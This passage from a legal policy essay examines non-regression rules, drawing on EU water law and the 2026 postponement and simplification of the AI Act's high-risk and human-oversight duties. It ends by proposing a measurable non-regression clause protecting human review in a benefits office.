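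Comparing each law with both levels would solve this problem, but courts would still have to decide which exceptions to allow. The Water Framework Directive permits deterioration for some new projects if the public interest is strong enough, no significantly better environmental option is feasible and affordable, and the government takes all practicable steps to limit the harm. The European Parliament's *Review of the lists of pollutants affecting surface waters and groundwater* says that the 2026 amendment adds a definition of deterioration alongside its exemption for temporary harm. In the Weser ruling, the CJEU had read the directive as allowing even temporary deterioration only under strict conditions. An exception can also lower the baseline for the next decision if officials then compare new projects with the damaged river.

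A non-regression rule bans deterioration but does not require improvement from a poor starting level. Van Rijswick and Backes cite an estimate that the share of EU surface waters in good condition would rise only from 43% to 53% between 2009 and 2015, even though the directive required improvement as well as banning deterioration.

The rule can also keep a bad law in place. If every safeguard is permanent, lawmakers may hesitate to try new ones, and officials may have to keep a useless form because removing it would look like reducing protection. One remedy is to protect what people can achieve instead of the procedure, in line with Sen's distinction between capabilities and goods.

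### The changes to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026 at the earliest. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing and simplifying some of the Act's requirements. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

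| Subject | Original AI Act | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties apply from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties apply from August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organizations must ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | They must support its development but need not guarantee any level |
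| AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The main reason given for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

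Critics called the changes a regression from the start. Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, which 127 organizations signed before the Commission published its plans, warned of the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history", though it also covered planned changes to other digital laws. In May 2026, Amnesty International and eight other groups urged lawmakers to reject the final AI deal. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society law group ECNL, accused the Commission of failing to justify the effect on fundamental rights and of consulting mainly businesses.

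The Commission answered that it was simplifying the rules, not lowering protection. The regulation likewise describes its changes as "without reducing the level of protection" the Act seeks. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, an absolute ban on regression would have made the overregulation harder to fix.

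Whether the postponement is a regression depends on the reference date. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the deal a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The postponement removed no oversight requirement that was in force in July 2026, but people lose 16 months of the protection from hiring and credit systems that the EU adopted in 2024. The 2024 law is the better reference point, because otherwise lawmakers could promise a safeguard and postpone it forever without this counting as a loss of protection. The missing standards are a reasonable justification for some delay, but not necessarily for one this long.

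The change to the staff knowledge duty is easier to judge. The duty had applied since February 2025, and the new version requires less, so it is a regression by either comparison. Defenders of the change can justify it by arguing that the old duty burdened small firms too heavily, but the requirement is still lower than it was.

The delay can also have a permanent effect, because the Act largely exempts systems that were on the market before the requirements began. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 would have had to comply under the original date. With the delay, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

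The 2026 regulation contains one non-regression rule. The Commission may limit certain duties, including human oversight, for AI in some regulated products, but only if other EU laws provide equivalent protection and the Act's "overall level of protection" does not fall. The overall test alone would have the weakness that the CJEU found in the Weser case, but requiring an equivalent for each duty makes it harder to trade human oversight for, say, better record-keeping. The rule doesn't cover the postponement.

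### A non-regression clause for human review

A law protecting human review would have to settle several points in advance. The table suggests rules for a benefits office.

| Point to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What is protected | Claimants can get a wrong refusal reversed before their rent is due |
| Elements | The share of test objections that succeed in time, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the share of reviewers' corrections that the office carries out |
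| Reference point | The average of the first two years' results for each element, or the required level if that is higher |
| Decline | A fall of more than 5 points in any element, whether it happens at once or in small steps |
| Cause | Staff cuts and poor enforcement count as well as changes to the rules |
| Exceptions | Emergencies only, for at most six months, after which the earlier level applies again |
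| Proof and remedy | The office must justify any decline to an independent body, which can order it to restore the earlier level |

The 5-point margin allows for chance. With 1,000 test objections a year and a success rate of about 80%, sampling error alone would seldom make the rates in two years differ by more than about 3.5 points. A smaller office would need a wider margin or several years of results.

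The reference point should rise when results improve. Otherwise, an office that went from 80% to 95% could later fall back to 80% and still meet it. But if each good year immediately became the new minimum, managers would have a reason to avoid improving. A compromise would be to review the reference point every five years and raise it if the higher results have lasted, but never lower it. The original level should stay on record.

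The clause should also apply from the day lawmakers adopt it, even if the office has a later deadline for complying. Any postponement would then need the same justification as a cut.

France's experience with neonicotinoids shows that an ordinary law can restrain officials but not a later parliament, which can amend or repeal it. A clause in a constitution or treaty is harder to change, but also harder to correct if it is badly written. An ordinary law could still require any bill that weakens human review to state the expected loss for each element and to come with an independent assessment, so that parliament could not pass off a lower standard as a simplification.
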